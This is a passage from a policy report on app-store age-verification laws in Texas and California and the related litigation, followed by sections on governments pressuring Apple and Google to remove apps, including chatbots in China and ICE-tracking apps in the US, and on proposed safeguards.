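3. The store asks the parent about this one app. The request has to cover the app's age rating, the content behind the rating and what the app does with personal data. A store that accepts blanket consent for several downloads breaks the law.
4. The store lets the chatbot's developer look up her age category and whether her parent agreed. This is the age signal.
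5. The developer must use the signal to confirm both facts. It may use the data only to apply age limits, comply with the law or set safety features, and it must delete the data after the check.

A minor needs a parent's consent again for each purchase inside the app and after any significant change to it, and the parent can withdraw consent later. Each violation can cost a company up to $10,000.

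Apple requires every new Texas user under 18 to join a family group and ask permission for each download, whatever the app's age rating, so even a 17-year-old needs permission to install a weather app. Parents can't turn off this requirement.

The law does not ban any app for any age. A parent can approve an adults-only companion app for the 14-year-old, and the developer then has no duty under this law to change how the chatbot talks to her. The store has a defence for getting her age wrong if it consistently followed widely adopted industry standards, and the developer has one if it relied on the store in good faith. So if the store mistakes her for an adult, it is possible that nobody is liable.

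### Who and what the Texas law leaves out

A minor can download some emergency apps, such as crisis hotlines, without consent. A government body, nonprofit or authorised emergency service must be involved in running the app, and the app can't require an account. Apps from nonprofits that run college admission tests are also exempt. A general chatbot is unlikely to qualify, even though some teenagers turn to one in a crisis.

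The law also doesn't apply to apps that come with the phone, according to the federal court that first reviewed it. That excludes built-in AI assistants and browsers.

The biggest gap is existing accounts. The store's duty to verify an age begins when a person "creates an account". Apple applies its Texas rules to accounts created on or after June 4, 2026, and Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* gives May 28 as its cut-off. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had read the law more broadly, warning when it announced its lawsuit that everyone with an existing account would have to be checked (CCIA, 2025). The stores' reading fits the wording better, but under it a 15-year-old who had an account before the cut-off notices no difference.

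If children typically opened their first account at 10, those who did so just before the cut-off would not turn 18 until 2034, so the law would take about eight years to cover every minor. Alabama avoided this delay by requiring stores to verify the age category of every account holder.

### California asks for an age without checking it

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), passed in 2025, requires operating systems to ask for the user's age or birth date at device set-up, starting January 1, 2027. A parent can answer for a child. The operating system then sends apps an age bracket that doesn't identify the user, according to *AB 1856* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the law.

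| | Texas, SB 2420 | California, AB 1043 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | App store, when someone creates an account | Operating system, at device set-up |
| Evidence of age | A "commercially reasonable" check | The age that the user or parent enters |
| Parent's consent for each app | Required | Not required |
| What the developer learns | Age category and consent status | Age bracket |
| Devices | Mobile devices | Mobile devices and computers |

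California's version is much less intrusive because nobody has to show a document, but a teenager who sets up her own laptop can enter any birth date. The law's main effect is on developers. A developer that receives an age signal is treated as knowing the user's age range, so it can't later claim it didn't know. The 2025 text also gave operating system providers until July 1, 2027 to ask for an age on devices already set up, a group that the Texas stores leave alone.

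The dispute over AB 1856 then centered on how widely the system should apply. One version would have required every web browser and website to ask for users' ages. Legislators dropped that requirement by July 2026 and kept an exemption for open-source operating systems, which volunteers often maintain. CyberInsider (2026) reported that the amended bill passed the Senate 39–0 on August 26 and the Assembly 69–0 the next day, then went to Governor Gavin Newsom. EFF withdrew its opposition to the amendment but still regards the underlying law as a threat to anonymity, privacy and security.

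### The lawsuits so far

The Texas law has been blocked and revived within a few months:

- In October 2025 CCIA and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a youth advocacy group, filed separate suits.
- On December 23, 2025, nine days before the law was due to start, Judge Robert Pitman in Austin blocked it.
- In late May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the state enforce the law while the appeal continued. It gave its reasons only on June 4. Eric Goldman, a law professor who opposes all such mandates, argues in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that an unexplained order is almost impossible to appeal.
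- On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to step in, without comment, as Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, reported.
- On August 4 the Fifth Circuit heard the appeal itself. No decision appears to have followed by early December.

The Supreme Court's refusal left the law in force but did not settle whether it is constitutional.

Other states are waiting for the result of the Texas case. CCIA sued Utah in February 2026, although Deseret News (2026) noted that Utah's law differs from the Texas one in ways that might help it survive. *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026) reports that enforcement in Utah was then delayed and that Louisiana postponed its own law until 2027.

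Alabama's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In October, CCIA sued to block it, calling it "a broad censorship regime". The state's attorney general, Steve Marshall, is taking public comments on how stores should verify ages until January 8, a week after the law is due to take effect (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*).

Congress has its own App Store Accountability Act, still a proposal in August, which would require parental consent nationwide. A rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act, would split the work between stores and apps. The GUARD Act, which two senators introduced in October 2025, would regulate chatbot companies directly. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages.

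### Is an app store more like a bookstore or a shopping mall?

American judges apply one of two tests to most restrictions on speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Much of the Texas case depends on which test applies.

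The closest precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld another Texas law, which requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep such material from minors and that the burden on adults is incidental.

Pitman thought the new law was quite different because it covers nearly every app. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2025), he compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter. Minors would need permission to download apps from the Associated Press or Sports Illustrated. He applied strict scrutiny, partly because the exemptions depend on an app's subject. For example, a teenager would need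 a parent's consent to download a newspaper's app but not one from the College Board, which runs admission tests.

The Fifth Circuit thought Pitman had probably used the wrong test. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), it treated an app listing as an offer of a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. Downloading an app also means accepting a contract, which sometimes waives the right to sue. The court took its wording for intermediate scrutiny from *Free Speech Coalition* and found that Texas would probably win. One of the three judges agreed only with the result. At the August hearing, the state's lawyer, William Peterson, said an app store is more like a shopping mall than a bookstore.

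The contract argument is a good reason for parents to approve the terms their children accept. It is a weaker reason to make adults prove their age before downloading a newspaper, though a store can't identify minors without checking everyone. The full Fifth Circuit has agreed to rehear a related dispute over a Texas law that makes companies filter content for minors, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. The court's decision may affect the answer.

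The precedents suggest that a narrow age-check law for chatbots is more likely to survive in court than a broad one. An age check for sexual role-play bots would be close to the pornography law that the Supreme Court upheld, while one for every chatbot would also cover homework help and face Pitman's objection. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined to treat them as speech at that early stage of the case.

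### What store checks can do about chatbots

SB 2420 has no AI-specific rules and treats a companion app the same way as a game. However, both courts in the Texas litigation mentioned chatbots in discussing harm to children. Pitman cited a brief about suicides that followed chatbot conversations, and the Fifth Circuit quoted a brief that described children "encouraged toward self-harm by chatbots".

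The Fifth Circuit answered that parents need accurate information before they agree. That information comes from the developer, who chooses the age rating. Developers' ratings are already unreliable for image apps, and a chatbot is harder to rate because it has no fixed content. Apple tells developers to consider AI assistants and chatbots when they fill in its rating questionnaire, but a developer can only estimate what the model will write. Pitman complained that the law gave no guidance on choosing a rating. The Fifth Circuit thought industry standards were enough guidance, and the law protects developers who apply them in good faith.

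Parental consent works poorly for general chatbots because they have so many uses. A parent who approves one for algebra has also approved it for late-night conversations about self-harm. If the chatbot is built into a messaging app, the parent may not think of the app as a chatbot.

Changes made after a parent approves an app are another problem. The law requires a developer to notify the store before making a significant change to its terms of service or privacy policy, and a change is significant if it materially alters how the app works. A developer that replaces the model on its server without changing its terms could argue that it doesn't have to notify the store. The Fifth Circuit leaned towards a broader reading, under which a change is significant if it could influence whether a parent allows the app. But AI companies update their models every few weeks, so under that reading parents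 could receive so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

The age signal may be more useful than the consent. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, puts extra duties on a company that knows a user is a minor. Its chatbot must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and the company must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Companies can avoid such duties if they don't know who is under 18, but once AB 1043 starts, the age bracket the phone sends should give them that information. Newsom signed 12 more child-safety bills in September 2026, including rules for chatbots, according to *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (Austin, 2026) and *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans* (Liu and Alajaji, 2026).

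Companies can also use the signal to enforce their own rules. Character.AI, a companion service, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour in early 2026 to give likely minors a more restricted version. Both could use a store's signal as a second source of evidence about users' ages.

### Chatbots on the web

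Stanciuc (2026), in *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*, saw the July decision as the clearest sign yet that app stores are replacing websites as the place where Americans' ages are checked. That works poorly for chatbots because many also run in a browser. The 14-year-old in Houston can skip the whole process by opening the companion's website. Her phone came with a browser, so she needs no permission to install one, and the store sends the site no age signal.

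The older Texas law covers only websites where more than a third of the content is sexual. That threshold would be hard to apply to a chatbot that writes each reply on request.

California considered closing this gap and decided not to. EFF had warned that the plan would force every browser and website to collect users' ages, treating recipe pages and political blogs like chatbots. A narrower rule could have covered only chatbot sites, and the companies that run them would then have had to ask users their ages.

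According to Stokel-Walker, the European Union instead supports a non-binding minimum age of 16 for both AI companions and social media, and would link it to an official app for proving one's age. A government can confirm ages more reliably than a store, and websites could accept the same proof as apps, but this approach raises its own privacy questions.

### How accurately can software judge a teenager's age?

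A store can check an identity document, look for an adult's payment card or estimate age from a photo of the user's face. Checking documents is the most accurate method, but some adults don't have one, and many who do would rather not hand it over. Face estimation requires less personal information but makes more mistakes.

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a person's face, using about 11.5 million official photographs. On visa photos, the most accurate program was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years in a 2014 test. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces. Newer programs may be more accurate, though errors may be larger on selfies taken in a dark bedroom.

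An average error of about three years is fine for telling a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old, but not for enforcing an age limit of 18. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9. On that basis, the table shows how often people of different ages would pass as adults, with cut-offs at estimated ages of 18 and 25.

| True age | Passes with cut-off at 18 | Passes with cut-off at 25 |
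|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 21 | 78% | 15% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

With the cut-off at an estimated age of 18, a face-based check passes two in five 17-year-olds. Raising the cut-off to 25 stops nearly all of them but sends 85% of 21-year-olds to a second check, usually with a document. Real error rates won't match these figures exactly, but any face-based check involves this trade-off. Australia's government-commissioned trial of age-assurance technology, which reported in 2025, also recommended a fallback method for people close to the limit.

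A higher cut-off doesn't help sort teenagers into the Texas age categories. The 16-to-17 category spans only two years, less than the average error, so software can't reliably place someone in it from a photo. In practice, the Texas check can separate most adults from most children, but to sort minors by age, the stores will mostly depend on the birth date a parent enters, much as in California.

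Age checks make more errors in actual use. Among the Australian children who kept a social media account after the ban, 18% had passed an age check that got their age wrong, and some platforms allowed repeated attempts. SB 2420 doesn't set a maximum error rate or limit retries. According to iClarified, developers can see from Apple's signal how the store established the user's age, so a companion app could trust a checked document more than a typed birthday.

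### The first months in Texas

Neither the state nor the stores appear to have published how many Texans have gone through a check, how often parents refuse, or how many minors are classified as adults. Many companies stopped preparing after Pitman's ruling and had to start again in June, according to *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

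The limited evidence comes from developers. In July 2026, a developer on Apple's forum wrote that Apple's system still reported a tester in Texas, with a Texas account, as not subject to the age rules. The thread, *DeclaredAgeRange API not triggering in regulated regions (Brazil, Utah)* (2026), contains a second, similar complaint. The Texas result could be a fault, or the tester's account may have been created before June 4, which would give the same result under Apple's own rules. Either way, a chatbot company checking its Texas users this summer would have received an age signal for very few of them.

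Meanwhile, Google is extending a voluntary version to the rest of the world. In July, Feng (2026) announced in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* that the age signal already available in Brazil would reach Australia and Canada by mid-August and all users later in the year. Outside places with a legal mandate, parents choose whether to share a child's age range, and developers choose whether to ask for it. The signal is therefore useful to careful chatbot companies, but nothing there requires careless ones to use it.

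### Who wants store checks, and what each side gains

Meta, X and Snap sent Alabama's legislators a joint letter supporting the law, and Nicole Lopez, a Meta executive, told a House committee in 2025 that "This is what parents want." Her claim has some support, as Stokel-Walker cites a figure that 88% of parents think stores should ask them before a child downloads an app. The companies would also benefit, because the store would take on the liability and sign-up friction that Livingstone says platforms want to avoid. The same benefit would extend to Meta's chatbot and to Grok, which shares an owner with X.

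Child-safety groups such as the Digital Childhood Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation filed briefs supporting Texas. They want parents to have one place to say no, instead of dozens of separate settings. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Alliance, but the groups' argument doesn't depend on Meta's motives. The Coalition for a Competitive Mobile Experience, which wants to loosen Apple's and Google's control of phones, also sided with the state.

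Apple doesn't want to be legally responsible for verifying ages or ensuring that developers follow the rules, and it objects to collecting the documents that age checks require. Tim Cook has urged lawmakers to let parents state a child's age when they create the account, which is close to the California model. Google wants developers to choose the protections that suit their apps. Both companies have sound privacy arguments, since a store that checks everyone must handle sensitive data about millions of adults. They also earn commission on in-app purchases, and requiring consent for every teenager's purchase will reduce sales.

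According to Deseret News, CCIA's members include Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta, so the trade group is suing to overturn laws that Meta promotes. The *Amicus Brief* (2026) from ACT, an association of app developers, argues that the Texas law moves costs and legal risk onto the small firms least able to bear them, including those whose apps pose no particular risk to children. Apple has been among ACT's sponsors, but the complaint is reasonable because a two-person company with a calculator app has to build the same age-signal system as the maker of a companion chatbot.

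Civil-liberties groups have less money at stake. EFF opposes age verification in general because it threatens anonymous access to lawful speech. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas objects on behalf of teenagers, who would lose access to apps their parents disapprove of. For some, that could include a chatbot they ask about sexuality or trouble at home. News organisations including the Associated Press and the New York Times Company also backed the challenge, and they would lose young readers who never ask a parent for permission.

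## How have governments used app stores to censor?

Age checks make it harder for teenagers to get news apps. Some governments have gone further and had app stores remove news apps, VPNs, protest maps and chatbots for everyone in the country. They have used legal orders, threats against the stores' local employees, and demands with no legal force.

### Orders against VPN and news apps

In 2017 Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store because their developers had no government licence. It told two US senators that it had removed 674 that year. Many people in China rely on VPNs to reach foreign news sites and social networks that the government blocks.

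Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, took the same approach in 2024. Apple removed 190 apps in Russia between 2022 and 2024, about 98 of them VPNs, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). Others came from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty and opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation. The foundation's app randomly picked one of Vladimir Putin's three opponents for people who wanted to vote against him in the 2024 presidential election.

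Apple said that if it broke Russian law it might have to close its store there, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay. The argument has some merit, because closing the store would cut Russians off from all its other apps. But Apple could use the same argument to justify obeying any order from any government.

In October 2026, India's IT ministry had Apple remove Bitchat from its Indian store under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. The app, built by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, passes messages between phones by Bluetooth, so it works without an internet connection. *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that Apple's notice told Dorsey to contact the ministry with questions. The notice described the content only as "illegal in India".

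### China's licence for chatbots

On August 1, 2023, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-style services from its Chinese store. The removal is the clearest example of a government using an app store to enforce AI licensing.

Apple's removal of ChatGPT-like apps in China involved two sets of rules. The first, in force since January 2023, covered "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Apple notified developers that they needed a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to offer such services, according to Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. Seven regulators issued the second set, on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, two weeks after the removals. These rules required companies to register a service and complete a security assessment before launching it, according to w.media's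 *Apple Removes ChatGPT-style Apps from Chinese App Store* (2023). Services open to the public also had to "adhere to core socialist values" and avoid producing false information.

| App | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCat | A popular app that ran on ChatGPT, with no licence | Removed |
| ChatGAi Plus | A chatbot and translator, ninth among paid apps | Removed |
| Spark | A chatbot from the Chinese company iFlyTek, using its own model | Removed, back the next day after an update |
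| ERNIE Bot | A chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu | Stayed, though only invited users could chat with it |

According to TechNode (2023), a source close to the regulators told Chinese media that the apps had problems with how they collected and used data, and that most would wait a long time to return. iFlyTek waited about 12 hours to return. These few cases suggest that the licence favoured large Chinese companies over small developers who relied on a foreign model.

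The government decided which models were acceptable, and Apple kept the others out of its store. This avoided the main weakness of app review for AI, because Apple only had to check whether the developer had a licence and didn't have to judge anything a chatbot had written.

Apple had already removed Chinese games without licences in three rounds of about 30,000, 94,000 and 44,000, according to AppleInsider's *Apple removes over 100 ChatGPT-like apps from China's App Store* (2023).

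Nobody appears to have published figures on what the chatbot apps' users did next. They may have kept the apps on their phones, as TikTok's American users did, but the apps would have worked only while the developers' servers were running and reachable from China.

### Threats over a Russian voting app

Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, Navalny's team released an app that told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Apple and Google removed it on the first day of voting. The New York Times reported that Russian officials had threatened to prosecute Google employees in the country, naming specific individuals.

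Two months earlier, Russia had passed a law requiring large foreign technology companies to open local offices, which put more employees where its police could arrest them. A company can appeal against a fine, but an employee facing arrest may not have time to wait for a court. The timing also mattered, because an app that helps people choose a candidate is of no use after the election.

### ICEBlock and similar apps in the United States

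ICEBlock let iPhone users mark on a map where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants. Apple approved it in April 2025. It reached the top of the App Store chart that summer, after CNN profiled its developer, Joshua Aaron, and eventually passed a million users, according to a letter to Apple from Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee.

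On October 2, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, and Apple did so the same day. By the next day, Apple had also removed similar apps. Raskin says it removed at least five and acted before receiving any formal request. Google removed a similar app called Red Dot.

Apple gave the developers and the public different reasons for removing the apps. It told developers that they had broken guideline 1.1.1, which bans "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". In public it cited safety risks that law enforcement had reported. In July 2026 it told Raskin that it had reviewed the apps again after a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas on September 24, 2025, and two detainees died. Apple said precise locations could give attackers a "potential roadmap for targeted violence". *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over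 fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had raised some of the concerns behind the decision.

The danger was plausible, since the FBI said the gunman had researched how to track ICE agents. But in its account the FBI did not say that he had used ICEBlock or any similar app, according to Novaknown's *Apple's ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026). When Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Apple and Google in December 2025 about apps that track federal officers, they still stated as fact that he had used ICEBlock.

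Apple's explanation doesn't account for every app it removed. One of them, Eyes Up, archived videos of ICE operations and sent no alerts about officers' locations. Apple knew what the app contained when it reviewed it in August 2025. Meanwhile, Waze, Google Maps and Apple's own Maps still let drivers report police locations.

The removals hurt some apps more than others. Eyes Up still had its website, but ICEBlock had neither a website nor an Android version, so Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, expected that its removal would eventually end the app. He compared the case with HKmap.live, a map that Hong Kong protesters used to track police in 2019. Apple removed that app too, and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said people were misusing it, but users could still open the map in a browser.

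### When does a request become a threat?

The First Amendment restricts the government but doesn't stop a private company from removing an app. American courts therefore have to decide when a company's choice to remove an app is really the government's choice. Lawyers call government pressure on a company to make such a choice "jawboning".

The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had used her power over insurers and banks to make them stop doing business with it. The Court held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An official may forcefully criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but may not use state power to punish speech or to make a private company punish it. The Court relied on *Bantam Books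 v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors to drop titles it found objectionable.

Courts look at the official's wording and tone, at her power over the company, at whether the company took her words as a threat, and at whether she mentioned consequences. Those questions are easier to answer when officials boast. In *Rosado v. Bondi*, the maker of Eyes Up and the owner of a Facebook group about ICE sightings in Chicago sued over the removals. Judge Jorge Alonso ruled in April 2026 that they would probably win, for reasons that Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, sets out:

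- Apple and Facebook had each reviewed the content earlier and accepted it.
- Both companies changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them.
- Bondi and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, took public credit for the removals.
- Both officials also spoke of prosecutions in terms that the judge read as veiled threats.

Goldman asks whether the case would have come out differently if the two officials had simply thanked the companies for their help, and it might well have. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a suit over the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show that those contacts had caused the removals they complained about. Private pressure is therefore harder to challenge in court than pressure that officials boast about on television, although it may work just as well.

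The same test applies to pressure over AI. The three senators who asked Apple and Google to remove Grok in January 2026 published their letter and had no power to prosecute, so their request looks like persuasion. San Francisco's letters about face-swap apps threatened penalties, but under a published statute that the companies could contest in court.

### What the published figures leave out

Russia accounted for 1,213 of the 2,045 apps that Apple removed on government demand in 2025, followed by Vietnam with 335, China with 196, South Korea with 108 and India with 54. Russia's total had been 7 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). Apple doesn't name the apps, but the Russian outlet iStories thinks most were VPNs. Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, sent Google 801 demands in 2025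 to remove services for getting round internet blocks, which supports that guess. Google's figure counts demands rather than removed apps, so it isn't comparable with Apple's.

China's total fell from 1,307 removals in 2024 to 196 in 2025. However, 1,131 of the 2024 removals were games without licences, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. That leaves 176 other removals in 2024, so the number of these may not have fallen at all.

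The report misses several kinds of government influence:

- It leaves out removals that follow informal pressure. All 39 American removals in Apple's figures were ByteDance apps, so ICEBlock and the others don't appear. Apple's reports in 2021 had a separate count for government requests that alleged a breach of the store's own rules, and the 2025 report has none.
- It counts trade restrictions separately. Apple removed 377 apps in 2025 under the export-control clause of its developer contract, presumably to comply with US sanctions, and none of them is among the 39.
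- It can't show which apps never reached the store. Apple rejected 495,673 submissions under its legal rules, which also cover privacy and copyright, and doesn't report how many of those rejections were due to local censorship.
- It gives an illegal casino and an opposition newspaper the same weight.

Outsiders look for unannounced removals by searching each national store for the same apps. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, does this through its AppleCensorship project. The searches can show that an app is missing, but not why. An app that a bank never offered in China looks the same as a newspaper app that Apple removed there.

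### Why Apple and Google are easy to press

An official who wants an app removed has very few companies to pressure. Sethi (2025), in *No Kings, No Monopolies*, argues that pressure on one company would hardly matter if users could turn to rival stores. This is right about informal pressure, because a small store with no other business before the federal government has less to fear from an attorney general. But competition doesn't help against a law that binds every store. For example, China's Android stores compete with one another, and the government can regulate all of them.

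Apple and Google also have staff and revenue in the countries that make demands, and Russia has used these as leverage. It threatened Google's employees in 2021, and in 2024 it left Apple worried about the future of its whole Russian store.

Apple's and Google's app store rules are broad enough to justify almost any removal. Apple's Guideline 1.1.1 is meant to protect people from abuse over things like race or religion, but Apple used it against a video archive of government officers at work. Google reportedly described ICE agents as a "vulnerable group" when it removed the app Red Dot. The ACLU worries that if officials claimed an app like ICEBlock promoted physical harm, Apple could withdraw the app's Notarization, which would also keep it out of rival app stores in the EU.

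The ACLU makes a similar argument about Google's developer verification. A government could tell Google to treat a particular developer as a bad actor, which would stop that developer's apps from installing normally, even from outside Google Play. Google now allows a slower way to install unverified apps, which would limit the effect.

Developers have little recourse. They appealed 26,305 removals from Apple's store in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says most of these appeals concerned fraud or illegal apps. That may be true, but nobody outside the company can check. All but one of the developers of the ICE apps kept appealing, and Raskin says none succeeded.

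### Would AI rules add to the danger?

Supporters of AI rules for app stores can answer that governments already have this power. Bondi got ICEBlock removed without a new statute, and Apple didn't need a new guideline to remove it. A statute is also more open than an informal request. The law against TikTok had a public text, the Supreme Court reviewed it before it took effect, and Apple counted the apps it withheld. After removing the ICE-related apps, Apple took nine months to give a congressman a fuller explanation.

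The TikTok case also shows how a law can give an official informal leverage over companies. Attorney General Bondi gave Apple and Google the written assurance that shielded them from the law's penalties, and eight months later she demanded ICEBlock's removal. Nothing public suggests that she mentioned TikTok, but a company that depends on an official's promise not to enforce one law has a reason to please her on other matters.

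Critics also warn that governments reuse rules for purposes nobody voted on. It has happened in several ways:

- Russia created a register of blocked websites in 2012 to protect children from material about drugs and suicide and from child abuse images. A law passed in late 2013 let prosecutors use blocking against calls for unauthorised protests, without going to court first. Roskomnadzor, which ran the register, is the agency that now has VPN apps removed.
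- In Britain, the telecoms company BT built a system called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block child abuse images on the Internet Watch Foundation's list. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use it against Newzbin, a site that helped people find pirated films.
- English-language reports often describe China's deep synthesis rules as rules on deepfakes. The definition also included generated text, so within seven months Apple was citing them to remove chatbots.

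The British and Russian cases began with nearly the same purpose but ended very differently. In Britain, a court extended BT's system to piracy in a public judgment about a named site, after film studios had argued for the block and BT had opposed it. Russia's legislators wanted the wider power and voted for it openly, so openness gave no protection. A public statute makes misuse easier to notice and challenge where courts are independent, but helps much less elsewhere.

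An AI rule in a democracy could also harm people elsewhere if Apple and Google had to build new tools to enforce it, because other governments could then demand that they use those tools. Apple has already checked AI licences in China, so it can hardly tell Russia that it has no way to do so. The harm therefore depends on what the rule would make the stores build that they don't already have.

A legal ban on nudify apps adds little risk of censorship, because both stores already ban them and a tester can check whether an app makes nude images. An order against a named company is more dangerous, because a government can use the same procedure against other companies. Licensing is the riskiest, because the store removes every unlicensed AI app, including apps that nobody has accused of harm. Compulsory phone filters carry a similar risk, because a government could later expand what they block.

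### Safeguards

Independent courts provide the strongest protection. After his ruling in *Rosado v. Bondi*, Alonso issued an order in May 2026 that barred officials from any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Apple into suppressing Eyes Up. It also required the government to notify Apple in writing within a week, including each person officials had contacted about the apps, so Apple's staff would know they were free to refuse. FIRE, the free-speech group that brought the suit, announced in *VICTORY* that the government agreed on November 12, 2026 to make the injunction permanent.

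The order covers only the two plaintiffs' services, so it doesn't protect ICEBlock, whose developer has a separate case that the government has asked a court to dismiss. A judge also can't order Apple to restore Eyes Up, because Apple has its own right to choose what it offers. By the time officials lost the case, Eyes Up had been off the store for more than a year.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to Apple's and Google's stores, relies more on documentation. When an authority orders a platform to act against illegal content, the order should identify the authority, cite the law, explain why the content is illegal, limit the territory it covers and say how to challenge it. The platform must then tell the developer about the order. When a store removes an app under its own rules, it must say which rule the developer broke, what facts it relied on and whether someone had reported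 the app.

Developers then have six months to complain to the store free of charge, and a person has to be involved in the decision. If that fails, they can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding, or to court. Small stores are exempt from most of these complaint duties, so the rival stores that competition law encourages may offer developers weaker protection than Apple does.

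Under these rules, Apple would have had to give the facts behind its decision about the ICE apps, and citing "mean-spirited content" would hardly have been enough. The law is weaker against private phone calls from ministers to Apple, because such calls are not orders and may leave no record. Few Europeans use the formal complaint routes they do have. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025 under an older EU regulation on fairness to business users, and says Apple took about four days over each.

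Notifying developers that their app is being removed is useful even when the order is unjust. Dorsey could publish Apple's notice about Bitchat within hours, and journalists could name the ministry responsible. In 2023 a screenshot of Apple's notice helped reporters explain China's chatbot removals. A full public list of removals would do more, because many small developers have no audience. Apple had not supplied a list of every app it removed after the Justice Department raised concerns when Raskin renewed his request for one in September 2026, so that someone independent could review the decisions.

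Narrow definitions limit which apps officials can ask a store to remove. A rule against software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent is hard to use against a chatbot or a news app. China's "deep synthesis" rules applied to both deepfakes and chatbots because they defined the term to cover nearly everything that generative AI does.

Legislators can also give a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. The EU did this in 2021 with a temporary law that let messaging services scan for child abuse images despite EU privacy rules. In 2024, as the deadline approached, legislators extended the law to April 2026. An expiry date on an app-store rule for AI would be more useful if the stores had to publish, before each renewal vote, a list of every app they had removed under the rule.

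## Would other companies in the chain enforce AI rules better?

Apple and Google are easy to pressure, but a nudify service also depends on other companies. It needs a model, a server, a way to reach customers and usually a way to charge them, and a different company may supply each. Governments and campaigners have pressured most of these companies since 2025, with mixed results.

### When should one company have to police another?

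The standard test comes from corporate law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for a wrong they didn't commit but could have prevented. He was writing mainly about lawyers and accountants whose clients break the law. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to internet companies and listed Kraakman's four conditions:

1. The wrong is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
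2. The third party has too little reason of its own to act.
3. The third party can and will prevent the wrong reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. The law can get the third party to detect the wrong at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, which for a filter includes blocking legitimate content. He distinguished bouncers, which turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, which know a client well enough to watch and influence what it does. App stores are mostly bouncers because they can't watch what a remote model generates.

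Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objected that this tradition treats the people being controlled only as possible wrongdoers and neglects their rights, such as free expression and privacy.

### The companies behind a fake nude

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images. They identified 11, in five roles:

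- **Creation:** training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites through which people use the models
- **Distribution:** the platforms and sites where people post the images
- **Discovery:** communities that teach people to make the images, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores
- **Infrastructure:** sites where developers share models and code, and service providers such as hosting firms
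- **Payment:** card companies and other payment processors

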